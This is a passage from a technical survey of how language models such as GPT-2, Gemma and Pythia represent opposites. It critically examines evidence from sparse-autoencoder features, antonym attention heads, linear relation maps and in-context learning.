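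One feature at layer 0 of GPT-2 small has two labels on Neuronpedia. The label from GPT-3.5 Turbo is "words related to location or position, especially noting opposites", and the one from GPT-4o mini is instances of the word "opposite". The second is much more plausible. The feature is active on only 0.016 percent of tokens, about one in 6,000. The SAE's input is the residual stream before the first layer, which contains only the token and its position, so the feature can't depend on whether an opposite pair is present.

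The feature promotes the token *opposite* with a score of 4.16, followed by *contrary*, *opposing* and *inverse* with scores around 1.5. At layer 0, these tokens are closer to a list of similar words than to next-token predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score tokens at the end, so a direction that resembles the vector for *opposite* will also give high scores to words with similar vectors.

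In later layers, the promoted tokens look more like words that follow *opposite* in ordinary text. According to Neuronpedia, a layer 8 feature that GPT-4o mini also labelled as the word "opposite" promotes *side*, *sexes*, *extremes* and *direction*. A layer 7 feature has a broader label, "references to concepts of opposites or opposing positions", but Neuronpedia lists similar tokens for it (*sides*, *sexes*, *halves*, *directions* and *poles*), and neither list contains the opposite of anything. The layer 7 feature probably responds to the word *opposite* and perhaps a few relatives such as *opposing*.

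Features like these may still contribute to a word-to-opposite map. In "The opposite of hot is", the word *opposite* specifies how the answer should relate to *hot*, and a feature at that word could carry this information to later positions. Ablating the feature might well stop the model from answering *cold*, but so would deleting *opposite* from the prompt, so the result would only show that GPT-2's answer depends on the instruction. A more informative experiment would insert the feature into a prompt with no instruction to give an opposite and check whether the model then produces one for each of *hot*, *big* and *late*.

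### Features for contrasting pairs

A feature for pairs such as *good* and *evil* would be a better candidate for an antonymy signal. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled one layer 6 feature "opposite pairs of concepts like good and evil, light and darkness, sweet and bitter", but Neuronpedia reports that the feature is active on 98.227 percent of tokens, which is too often for the label to describe when it is active. The feature may be weakly active almost everywhere and strongly active on contrasting pairs, but the tokens it promotes, such as *yours*, *publicly* and *legally*, don't suggest that.

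Two other labels also fail. GPT-3.5 Turbo described a layer 8 feature as "words related to contrasting or opposing ideas". The tokens it promotes on Neuronpedia include *ifice*, *acle*, *chard*, *chid* and *lando*. These form *orifice*, *oracle*, *orchard*, *orchid* and *Orlando* when they follow *or*, so the feature very likely responds to the token *or*. The label is understandable, because *or* often joins alternatives. A layer 10 feature has almost the same label, but Neuronpedia shows that it mainly promotes dashes and closing brackets.

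The closest candidate is a layer 5 feature that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "pairs of contrasting terms" and GPT-4o mini labelled as the conjunction "and". Neuronpedia lists *halves*, *sexes* and *genders* among the tokens the feature promotes. It is active on 0.148 percent of tokens, whereas *and* makes up two or three percent of ordinary English, so it responds to at most a small share of the uses of *and*, possibly those that join contrasting terms. The promoted words would also fit after *both*, which often introduces a pair.

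Even on the most favourable reading, this feature can't encode that two words are opposites. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at *and* in "good and evil" contain nothing about *evil*. A feature at *and* could only encode a prediction that something contrasting will follow. An antonymy signal has to appear at the second word of the pair or later.

A researcher could easily look for an antonymy feature in GPT-2 by running the model on "hot and cold", "big and small", "hot and warm", "hot and small" and "big and cold", and recording every sparse autoencoder feature's activation at the last word. An antonymy feature should be active in the first two phrases and inactive in the other three. Features for *cold* or *small* would fail this test because they would respond to those words in any pairing. Reversing the word order would help to separate antonymy from the familiarity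 of a stock phrase. Because this procedure doesn't depend on labels, it could also find a feature that the labelling models misdescribed.

### Do features for opposite words point in opposite directions?

An SAE might instead contain an axis of opposition, with one feature for each end. GPT-2 small has a layer 0 feature for the word *good*. If it were one end of a good–bad axis, *bad* should be among the tokens whose scores it lowers most. On Neuronpedia, *bad* is among the tokens whose scores it raises most, at 1.73, slightly below *decent* and slightly above *nice*, *excellent* and *great*. At layer 0, the list mostly reflects which words have similar vectors, and opposites do have similar vectors. The result is what one would expect if the SAE assigned a feature to the whole word, as in the toy example.

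A more systematic test compared 20 pairs of SAE features with opposite labels, such as happiness and sadness, in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The features came from Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google released for the model. The paired features did not point in opposite directions. At both layers examined, 10 and 20, their average cosine similarity was close to that of 20 random pairs, in both the encoder and the decoder. The measurement can detect alignment, because the encoder and decoder directions of the same feature had average similarities between 0.72 and 0.76. Searching for opposed directions also worked badly as a way to find opposite meanings. The most opposed pair at layer 10, with a cosine similarity of −0.99, consisted of a feature for "Great" in titles and one for questions about measurements.

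An average similarity near zero fits neither simple explanation, since opposite ends of one axis should give a similarity near −1 and whole-word features should give a clearly positive one. A mixture of the two could average near zero, but so could features that divide a word's meaning in a more complicated way. The pairs also depend on automatic labels, which are no more certain for Gemma than for GPT-2.

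Steering Gemma's answers to "How are you?" with the same features gave mixed results. Each condition had 20 responses, and GPT-4o judged their mood. Adding the sadness feature produced 8 sad responses. Subtracting the happiness feature, which should have a similar effect if the two are ends of one axis, produced 2 and left 15 unchanged. Adding sadness while subtracting happiness produced 12. Adding both features left 11 unchanged, so they may partly cancel. With so few responses, the difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance, and the combined intervention also changes the activation more. The small effect of subtracting happiness alone is better evidence, and it counts against a single axis, though a different steering strength might have worked better.

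The models could still have axes of opposition. Even if the features for *hot* and *cold* are at right angles, an axis can lie in the plane they span, so one has to look at features in groups to find it.

### Injecting and removing features that a probe selects

Diera and Scherp tested whether the information a linear probe uses to classify word pairs is concentrated in a small group of SAE features. They trained the probe on SAE features to distinguish their five classes of word pair and ranked the features for each relation by the absolute size of their weights. They then altered the top *k* features and recorded how the probe's decision changed.

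To choose *k*, they set an upper limit of 327 features, 1 percent of a dictionary of 32,768, and picked the smallest value from a fixed list that gave at least 90 percent of the effect at 327. That value was 296 for GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, about 90 percent of the upper limit, and 256 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a dozen features had carried most of the information, the smallest value on the list, 32, would have been enough. They based the choice on an average over relations, so antonymy could still be concentrated in fewer features than the other relations.

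In the first experiment, Diera and Scherp injected the antonym features into random word pairs. The change in flip rate is how much the injection increased the share of these pairs that the probe labelled as antonyms when it had to choose among the four real relations. In the second, they set the antonym features to zero for real antonym pairs. The drop rate is the share of pairs that the probe labelled correctly before the ablation and incorrectly afterwards. The table also gives the average change in the probe's margin for antonyms, on a standardised scale.

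| Antonym features | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected: change in flip rate | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Injected: change in margin | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.88 |
| Ablated: drop rate | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Ablated: change in margin | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.49 |

The features strongly affect the probe's decisions in Llama but hardly affect them in GPT-2. These results come from the layer with the largest change in margin, so the typical effect in GPT-2 is presumably even smaller. Pythia-70M is smaller than GPT-2 but shows larger effects, although the ±0.15 interval for its change in margin after injection almost includes zero. Diera and Scherp conclude that these effects depend on a model's capacity, but with three models that also have different SAEs, it is hard to separate capacity from the quality of the SAE's dictionary.

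As a control, they repeated each intervention with *k* randomly chosen features, averaged over five draws. The effect was always less than 10 percent of the effect of the selected features. This result is weak evidence because random features were very unlikely to have a large effect. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. If 500 features are active somewhere in a sentence, 296 random draws from 32,768 will include only four or five of them on average. A stricter control would use features that are as active as the selected ones on the same sentences but have small weights in the probe.

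That control would still leave the circularity of selecting features by the probe's weights and then measuring the probe. The probe's score for antonyms is a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_m f_m + b

and setting feature *j* to zero lowers it by exactly w_j f_j, whatever the feature means and whatever GPT-2 does with it. This would be just as true of a probe trained to recognise words with an even number of letters.

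The same arithmetic makes necessity and sufficiency hard to distinguish. Because the probe's score is a weighted sum, each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others do, so no feature can take over from another. Diera and Scherp note that keeping only the top features and removing only the top features change the score by the same absolute amount, so they use one value of *k* for both experiments. Flip rates and drop rates can still differ, because they start from different word pairs and depend on the rival relations. But they don't test for backup components in the model.

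The small effect in GPT-2 is the more interesting result because the design favours a large one. It may mean that evidence of antonymy is spread over many more than 296 features, or it may result from ranking features by weight alone. For example, a feature with a weight of 5 that is active on only 1% of antonym pairs, at a value of 1, adds 0.05 to the average score. A feature with a weight of 1 and a value of 2 on every pair adds 2, but ranks lower. Ranking features by their average contribution would show which explanation is right.

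Diera and Scherp claim nothing about the token that the model predicts, and this limit is built into the experiment, because they work with features pooled over all the tokens of a sentence. No position in GPT-2 ever holds this average, so there is no place to put the altered version back and let the remaining layers run. They suggest interventions on individual tokens as future work. For a set *S* of features at one position, that would be

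h′ = h − Σ f_j d_j, summed over the features in *S*

This removes the selected features and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Comparing the logits of *cold* and *hot* after the later layers have run would then test GPT-2 rather than the probe.

### Learning a subspace as a unit

Even with a better intervention, it is unclear whether individual features are the right units. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. Some features reappeared from run to run, and these accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Others did not reappear, but together they occupied subspaces that did. If an antonym feature in GPT-2 is unstable, a second SAE might not contain it, but might divide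 the same subspace into different features.

Dalili and Mahdavi offer a reason for this kind of fragmentation. Some concepts vary in two dimensions, such as the months of the year, whose activations form a ring. An SAE that can use only one direction at a time for such a concept needs a separate direction for each small stretch of the ring. They prove that, under mild conditions, the number of directions grows at least in proportion to 1/ε for a two-dimensional concept and 1/ε² for a three-dimensional one, where ε is the largest error allowed. They also show that the standard penalty favours extra directions even when the SAE already has enough to span the concept.

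Their alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, makes a small subspace the basic unit. It has *K* groups, and each group has an encoder matrix E_k and a decoder matrix D_k with a few directions each. For an activation *h*, the method computes

p_k = E_k h

for every group, keeps the *s* groups for which p_k is longest, and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is the sum of D_k p_k over the groups that remain. The version for GPT-2 small reads the residual stream before layer 7 and has 4,096 groups of six directions, so it has 24,576 directions in total, as many as the ordinary SAEs in the comparison. It keeps 20 groups per token.

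This design suits opposites because numbers within a group can be negative and groups are chosen only by length. In the toy example, suppose one group contains the temperature axis and the main direction that the two words share. *Hot* is (2, 5) and *cold* is (−2, 5). Both have a length of about 5.4, so they activate the same group and differ only in the sign of the first number. *Warm*, at (1, 5), falls between them. One group would therefore contain the whole scale, whereas an ordinary SAE would tend to have separate features for separate words. The group also defines a subspace that a researcher can ablate or patch.

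Dalili and Mahdavi ran a similar test on GPT-2 with ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, colours, directions and seasons. For each family, they chose the group, or up to six ordinary features, that best detected it. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the values of that group or those features which member of the family was present. It was right 86.2 percent of the time with subspace-aware SAEs and 68.9 percent with the best ordinary ones. A group thus tends to contain both the family and the position within it, as an axis of opposition would require. The subspace-aware SAEs were slightly less accurate at reconstructing activations. On a scale where the original activations score 100 percent and zeros score 0, replacing activations with these SAEs' reconstructions scored 98.7 percent, against 99.6 or 99.7 percent for the ordinary SAEs. Groups can also be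 broader than a single family. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, so a temperature group might also contain weather or food.

The researchers ran their causal experiments on Mistral-7B, which is about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. For each concept, they selected the group that best separated the concept's names from background text. They then removed the group's subspace from the activation at layer 8 and measured the total probability of those names as the next token. Removing the month group lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 percent, while removing the weekday group left it at 84.7 percent and removing a random subspace left it at 86.1. Removing the weekday group lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0 to 45.2 percent. Adding a vector from the month group to other prompts raised the probability of a month name from 5.6 to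 34.6 percent, and doubling the vector's strength raised it to 78.7 percent.

Unlike Diera and Scherp's experiment, this one measures what the model predicts and selects the group by a criterion that doesn't guarantee the result. The random control is weak, because a subspace of eight directions out of 4,096 contains on average only 0.2 percent of an activation's squared length. The weekday group is a better control because it is also a learned subspace and has a closely related meaning, yet removing it barely affected the model's predictions about months. This control would be stronger still if removing the weekday group took away as much of the activation as removing the month group does.

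For opposites, one would have to change the position within the group and see whether the answer moves from one end of the scale to the other, since the total probability of a family doesn't distinguish the two ends. Dalili and Mahdavi report a result of this kind for age in Mistral, where moving along a curve in the activations favours *senior* over *child*.

The corresponding experiment on GPT-2 small could use the prompt "The opposite of hot is", replacing the temperature group's numbers at *hot* with those from *cold* and leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer changed from *cold* to *hot*, the model would be using that subspace to determine which opposite to give. The control would be to patch a different group by the same amount. The hardest step may be finding the right group and understanding its coordinates, since, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge, learning a subspace doesn't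 automatically make its directions interpretable.

### Antonym features in a larger model

The candidates found so far in GPT-2 respond to the word *opposite*, to conjunctions or to single adjectives. A 2025 study found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model from Anthropic, that look much more like a map from a word to its opposite. The study used prompts asking for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, it built an attribution graph, which traces how active features contribute to one another and to the predicted token.

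The graphs show three separate groups of features. Early-layer features at the word *small* represent the size aspect of its meaning. A second group, in the middle layers at the last position of the prompt, activates just before the model predicts an antonym. A third group represents which language is being used. The antonym features don't represent any particular scale, so they resemble an instruction to produce an opposite.

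The researchers suppressed the antonym features and inserted features from the prompt "A synonym of small is". The model then produced a synonym of *small* in the prompt's language, even though both sets of features came from English prompts. In a second experiment, they left the antonym features alone and replaced the features for *small* with those for *hot*. The model then gave the opposite of *hot*, again in the prompt's language. The researchers could therefore change the operation and the word independently. Boosting a single output token could not explain both results.

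The synonym features had to be about six times as strong as in their original prompt, and the output changed at about four times. Such strengths take the model outside its normal range, so these features may not fully account for the computation. But a merely disrupted model would be unlikely to produce a correct synonym in three languages.

The antonym and synonym features also fit the pattern from Gemma. They have opposite functions, but their encoder directions all have positive dot products with one another, and the most opposed pair of decoder directions has only a slightly negative one. Subtracting the antonym features would therefore not be the same as adding the synonym features, so the experiment needed both steps.

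The antonym features seem to influence the answer *large* partly by changing where attention heads attend, but the attribution method treats attention patterns as given. Its graphs therefore don't show how the instruction to produce an opposite combines with the word *small*, which is the step where a general map would have to select the size scale. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs.

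Researchers can build attribution graphs for small models too. The method requires cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct the output of the MLPs instead of a residual stream activation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests these transcoders on GPT-2 small using year comparison, a task with an already known circuit. A graph for "The opposite of hot is" could show whether GPT-2 small also has general antonym features at *is*, or gets from *hot* to *cold* by a route specific to that pair.

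## Evidence from weights: attention heads that map a word to its opposite

A single attention head might map *hot* to *cold* by itself in the prompt "The opposite of hot is". A head's OV matrix is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can look for such a head without running the model.

### From input word to output word

Let e_hot be the vector for *hot* as an input word, and u_cold the column of the unembedding matrix that gives the logit for *cold*. A head that attends only to *hot* writes W_OV e_hot into the residual stream. Leaving aside the later layers and the final rescaling of the vector, this changes the logit of *cold* by

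u_cold · (W_OV e_hot)

Repeating the calculation for every pair of words gives a table with one row per input word and one column per output word. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, write this table as a matrix product, M = E W_VO U, where *E* contains all the input vectors and *U* all the output vectors. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, and researchers usually look only at selected words. A head that copies has high scores on the diagonal, where the input and output words are the same. A head that produces opposites should have low scores on the diagonal and high scores for the input *hot* with the output *cold*, and for the reverse.

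The table leaves out the QK matrix, so it doesn't show whether the head ever attends to *hot*. Computing it also requires choosing an input vector. A head in layer 8 receives the word's vector after the first eight layers have changed it, and the result can differ a lot from the original token vector. The usual approximation is to pass the token vector through the first layer's MLP. Elhelo and Geva do this for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters.

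### A search through 13 models

In 2024, a researcher used this method to look for antonym heads in 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. The test set had 54 pairs of common opposites, and each of the 108 words was a single token in every model. A head's accuracy was the share of words whose opposite had the highest output score among the 108. Random outputs would be right about 1 percent of the time. The best head in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, was right a little over 60 percent of the time. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as mapping *loud* to *soft*, which the list paired with *hard*.

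The researcher judged from plots of the tables that 11 of the 13 models had antonym heads. The smallest of the 11 had about 140 million parameters, close to the size of GPT-2 small. In the other two, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the best heads raised the scores of all words in the same category as the input. Given *hot*, such a category head promotes both *hot* and *cold*.

The score alone separates the two kinds of head poorly. The researcher chose pairs that were mostly unrelated to one another, so the list had few other words closely related to *hot* and *cold*. A head that promoted all temperature words equally would put these two at the top and rank *cold* first about half the time, so 60 percent is less impressive than a comparison with random outputs suggests. The plots are better evidence because the antonym heads did not raise the input word's own score along with its opposite's.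 In Pythia-2.8B, head 3 in layer 15 lowered the input word's score.

But a head that promotes related words while discouraging repetition would produce the same plot. Adding *warm* and *lukewarm* to the list would help rule this out. When the input is *hot*, an antonym head should rank *cold* above both, whereas the other kind of head would not necessarily do so.

Larger models tended to have higher-scoring heads, but the largest Pythia and GPT-2 models in the study scored lower than the next largest in their families. The researcher suggested that the largest models spread the computation across several heads. If so, looking at one head at a time would miss part of it.

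### Why an antonym head should have negative eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Suppose a matrix *A* turns the vector for *hot* exactly into the one for *cold*, and *cold* into *hot*. Then

A(hot − cold) = cold − hot = −(hot − cold)

A(hot + cold) = cold + hot

If a linear map turns each word in a pair of opposites exactly into the other, the difference between their vectors is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, and their sum is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The difference is the pair's axis of opposition, so the map must have such an axis as an eigenvector for every pair it handles.

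Suppose each word has a two-dimensional vector whose first number is polarity and whose second is membership in the temperature category, so that *hot* is (1, 1), *warm* is (0.5, 1) and *cold* is (−1, 1). A head with the matrix diag(−1, 1) reverses the sign of the first number and keeps the second, so it maps *hot* to (−1, 1), the vector for *cold*. The table compares this head with three others, scoring each word by the dot product of its vector with the head's output for *hot*.

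| Head | Matrix | *hot* | *warm* | *cold* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | diag(1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Category | diag(0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Antonym | diag(−1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Suppression | diag(−1, −1) | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |

The antonym head has to reverse polarity, which favours *cold* over *hot*, and keep the category, which favours *cold* over words unrelated to temperature.

The same design works for several scales at once. If temperature and size have separate coordinates, a head can reverse both polarities on every word. *Hot* has a size polarity of zero, so reversing that polarity changes nothing. The head therefore doesn't need to select the right axis, provided words are near zero on irrelevant axes. If *hot* were also nonzero on the good–bad axis, the head would reverse that too, and the result would no longer be exactly *cold*.

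A head in GPT-2 small can use at most 64 independent directions. If all 108 words in the test set had independent vectors, mapping each word exactly to its opposite would take 108 directions, because each of the 54 pairs needs one for its difference and one for its sum. In that case, one head couldn't map all the pairs exactly. It could still rank many opposites first, since that requires only approximately correct outputs, and pairs that share an axis would need fewer directions.

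### Negative eigenvalues in real heads

In the 2024 search, the top-scoring heads nearly always showed the predicted pattern. Their largest eigenvalues had negative real parts and imaginary parts close to zero, which correspond to reversal with hardly any rotation. In the antonym head of Pythia-1B, the size of these eigenvalues was close to 1. Neither a random sample of heads nor a category head in Pythia-1B showed the pattern. The comparison with the category head suggests that the pattern depends on more than promoting related words.

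However, heads that don't map words to their antonyms can also have negative eigenvalues. The suppression head in the table has them, although it only lowers the scores of the input word and its neighbours. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small that work against copying a name, and Elhelo and Geva's method classifies both as name suppressors from their weights. Comparing antonym heads with suppression heads would be a harder test than comparing them with a random sample.

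The prediction also assumes that a direction has the same meaning when a head reads from it and when later components use what the head writes. Suppose the input vectors are still *hot* (1, 1) and *cold* (−1, 1), but the output vectors store the category first and the polarity second, so that *hot* is (1, 1) and *cold* is (1, −1). The matrix

[0 1; −1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows, sends the input *hot* to (1, −1), the output vector for *cold*, and the input *cold* to (1, 1), the output vector for *hot*. It is a perfect antonym map, but it is also a rotation by 90 degrees, with eigenvalues *i* and −*i* and no negative real eigenvalue at all. The matrix [0 1; 1 0] sends each word to itself, so it only copies, yet its eigenvalues are 1 and −1.

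The researcher tried to isolate the reversing directions in the antonym heads and manipulate them directly, but the results were inconclusive. One explanation the researcher offered was that the heads also seemed to convert vectors from the form in which words enter the model to the form in which it predicts them, and individual eigenvectors don't capture this. An informal check was slightly more encouraging, because opposites fell on different sides of zero along the reversing directions more often than along other eigenvectors of the same head.

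Singular value decomposition may suit the problem better. It expresses a matrix as a sum of terms, each with a direction the head reads from and a direction it writes to, which can differ. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies it to the OV matrices of heads that support factual recall in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and converts the resulting directions into lists of tokens. In an antonym head, one would look for terms whose reading direction separates *hot* from *cold* and whose writing direction separates them with the opposite sign.

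Changing the input to a single antonym head could test whether the subspace affects the model's answer. Let *h* be the vector that the head reads at *hot*, and let *P* project onto the span of the reversing directions. Replacing *h* with h − 2Ph, for this head only, reverses the word's position along those directions. In the toy example, this turns *hot* into *cold* before the head reads it, so the head writes *hot*. If GPT-2's answer then shifted from *cold* towards *hot*, and an equally large change along other directions that the head reads did not cause the same shift, the subspace itself would be responsible. Without such a result, the eigenvalues support a hypothesis about how antonym heads work but don't establish that the model uses an axis of opposition.

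### What happens when the head is removed

The 2024 search also included an ablation experiment in the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads. The prompt listed pairs of opposites, one per line, such as *true false*, *hot cold* and *tall short*. The researcher mean-ablated one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second word of each pair. In two of the four models, the top-scoring antonym head had the largest effect of any head.

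Each model has so many heads that picking the most important one from its weights alone in two cases out of four would be very unlikely by chance. The test also measures the model's own predictions rather than the output of a probe. But the model has to recognise the pattern of the list before it can predict opposites, so heads that help with this will also matter. The researcher suggested this as one reason why other heads had large effects. Running the same ablations on a list of synonyms would show whether the antonym head is specific to opposites or helps to predict any related word.

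Even a perfectly specific ablation result would be evidence about the head as a whole, not about the reversing directions, because ablation removes everything the head writes, including the category information.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) looked at all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer, found the ten features that each head contributed to most, and judged by eye whether those features were related. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimate that about 90 percent of heads do at least two different things.

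Their list of notable heads doesn't include one for antonyms. The nearest is head 1 in layer 10, whose features concern physical or spatial properties, including *up* and *down*, *full*, and *hard* and *soft*. This head might help map words to their opposites, but two opposites can appear among its features without the head mapping one to the other. The missing antonym head is also weak evidence, because examining ten features per head could easily miss a less prominent role, and the method overlooks work that several heads share.

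### Antonym heads in GPT-2 XL

Elhelo and Geva applied the word table to 20 relations in six models, using a method they call MAPS. They collected word pairs for each relation and scored each head by the share of pairs for which the second word was among the head's ten highest-scoring outputs for the first. The outputs came from the model's whole vocabulary, which makes the test much harder than one using a list of 108 words. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 0.15, which for antonyms in GPT-2 XL means at least 14 of 92 pairs.

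| Model | Antonym heads | Best antonym score | Synonym heads | Best synonym score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.21 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.35 |

The 12 antonym heads in GPT-2 XL are 1 percent of its 1,200 heads, and chance is unlikely to explain most of them. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' OV matrices with random ones of the same size and similar spread, only 5 of the 1,200 passed the test for any relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

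Category heads are harder to rule out, because a head that promotes temperature words in general could place *cold*, *warm* and *chilly* among its ten highest outputs for *hot*. The lower synonym scores suggest that the antonym heads do more than promote related words. But many words have several synonyms, and only the one in the data set counted, so a high synonym score was harder to reach. Counting how often each head ranks the opposite above the synonym, using triples such as *hot*, *cold* and *warm*, would avoid this problem.

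To check whether the weights predict what heads do in practice, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about hot" and recorded which words each head's output promoted. Across the heads of GPT-2 XL, the antonym scores from the weights and from the outputs correlated at 0.96 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and at 0.85 when it attended normally. Few heads score highly, so these correlations probably reflect how consistently the same heads stand out on both measures. They describe only a head's output, which later layers may ignore.

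A head's weights can also encode a function that the head rarely performs. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 when measured from its weights. Its score was 0.23 on the document prompt but rose to 0.92 when the prompt contained examples of names being copied. An antonym head might similarly be active in a list of opposites but contribute little to ordinary sentences.

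Elhelo and Geva tested 13 relations by removing the heads that implement each one, but they did not test antonymy. Their results for other relations give some idea of what removing antonym heads would do. In GPT-2 XL, removing 38 heads that map countries to their capitals lowered accuracy on capitals from 88 percent to zero, while removing random heads lowered it only to 86 percent. Accuracy on a control task for a different relation stayed at about 71 percent.

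The heads for comparative adjectives (*high*, *higher*) were less specific. In Pythia 12B, removing 150 of them reduced accuracy on comparatives from 91 to 20 percent, but also reduced average accuracy on three control tasks from 92 to 63 percent. Antonymy resembles comparatives more than capitals, since it also relates words of the same kind, often adjectives. A test that removes antonym heads would therefore need control tasks with adjectives, such as synonyms or comparatives.

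If 12 heads in GPT-2 XL produce opposites, they could share one subspace or use several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the subspaces that different heads read from, and those they write to. In the model it studied, heads seemed to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones, though the effect was very weak. The same comparison for antonym heads would show whether they read polarity from shared directions or each handle different words.

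### One linear map for many layers

A word-to-opposite map could also involve many heads and MLPs. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the whole computation from a word to its answer is close to linear. They took the vector *s* for the word at a middle layer and the vector *o* from which the model predicts the answer at the last layer, and approximated the step between them as

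o ≈ βWs + b

*W* is the Jacobian averaged over eight examples. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. The vector *b* is the same for every word, and the constant β corrects the scale of *W*.

They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and included only examples that the model answered correctly. They call the map faithful when its top prediction for a new word matches the model's. The map was faithful for most words in 48 percent of the relations. The model also answered correctly where the map failed, so it must have found those answers in a way that one linear map doesn't capture. Their data set included antonyms, and Elhelo and Geva took many of their own antonym pairs from it.

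A map from words to their antonyms has to rely on *W*. Adding the same vector *b* to every word can't produce opposites in both directions, because if *hot* + *b* is *cold* and *cold* + *b* is *hot*, then 2*b* is zero. Nor can *b* supply the category, since it would have to add "temperature" to *hot* and "size" to *big*. For many other relations, *b* is important. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compares the full map with a version that uses only *W*. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, *W* alone was faithful in 90 percent of cases and the full map in 95 percent. For the other relations, the figures were 40 and 61 percent. The study left out gradable antonyms, where the comparison would have been most useful here, because of preprocessing problems.

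Hernandez and colleagues also used *W* to change the model's answer. If the model predicts *o* and the desired answer is *o′*, they add

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the word's vector and check whether the model then predicts *o′*. In practice they use an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions to which *W* responds most strongly. These directions form a subspace, and the test measures the model's own output. Applied to antonyms, it could change *hot* so that the model answers *small* instead of *cold*.

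As they note, however, the edited vector essentially approximates the vector for another word, here *big*. A successful edit shows that the subspace contains what the model needs to identify the word, which could be true without any axis of opposition. A more specific test would find an edit from *hot* and *cold*, then check whether it reverses words that were not used to find it, such as *boiling* or *chilly*.

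*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how specific such maps are by applying each relation's map to the words of every other relation. It concludes that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations, rather than encoding distinct relations, which also explains why a collection of maps can be compressed heavily with little loss of accuracy. A map built from antonym examples might therefore mostly extract which scale a word belongs to, and work almost as well on synonyms. The same distinction separates antonym heads from category heads, but here it applies to the whole model rather than a single head.

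*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* uses a probe to test whether a linear map from a word's vector reproduces the model's predictions. It avoids the Jacobian, which it calls a crude approximation. Across four data sets, linear maps worked better for some models, layers and query wordings than for others. Finding a linear map for opposites in GPT-J would therefore not show that GPT-2 small has one, and a map that works for "The opposite of hot is" would need to be tested separately in other sentences.

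## Evidence from example prompts: the antonym task and its function vector

Language models can work out a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. After "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", a capable model continues with *bad*, although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. By the last colon, the model must have some representation of the task, and one can look for it by comparing prompts that demonstrate opposites with prompts that don't. In a small model, the first step is to check how well it does the task.

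### How well small models produce opposites

GPT-2 small can follow examples like these, but opposites seem to be one of its weakest tasks. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella gave it 48 prompts, each with five examples of one task followed by a new word and a colon. The tasks were antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, plurals and capitalization. GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first on 35 of the 48 prompts (73 percent). Gemma-2-2B was right on at least 98 percent.

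The 73 percent is for all five tasks combined. If each task had nine or ten prompts, all 35 correct answers could have come from the four tasks other than antonyms. In a separate test with 60 word pairs per task, GPT-2 scored 90 percent on past tenses and 54 percent on capitals. Adler and colleagues call it competent at these two tasks and describe antonyms as the task at its "capability floor", so its antonym accuracy is probably below 54 percent. If its scores on past tenses and capitals were the same in the combined test, and it made no mistakes on plurals and capitalization, it would have got about two of its nine or ten antonym prompts right. This is only a rough guess because there were so few prompts, and the estimate would be higher if GPT-2 made mistakes on plurals or capitalization.

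A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model inferred the task. *Hot* and *cold* occur together so often that a model might continue "hot:" with *cold* whatever the examples are. Adler and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the right answer when the answers in the examples were wrong. It averaged 0.35 for antonyms, the highest of six tasks, compared with 0.11 for past tenses and 0.04 for translation into French. GPT-2's antonym accuracy would therefore be more informative if compared with its accuracy on the same prompts with the example answers shuffled.

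### How to build a function vector

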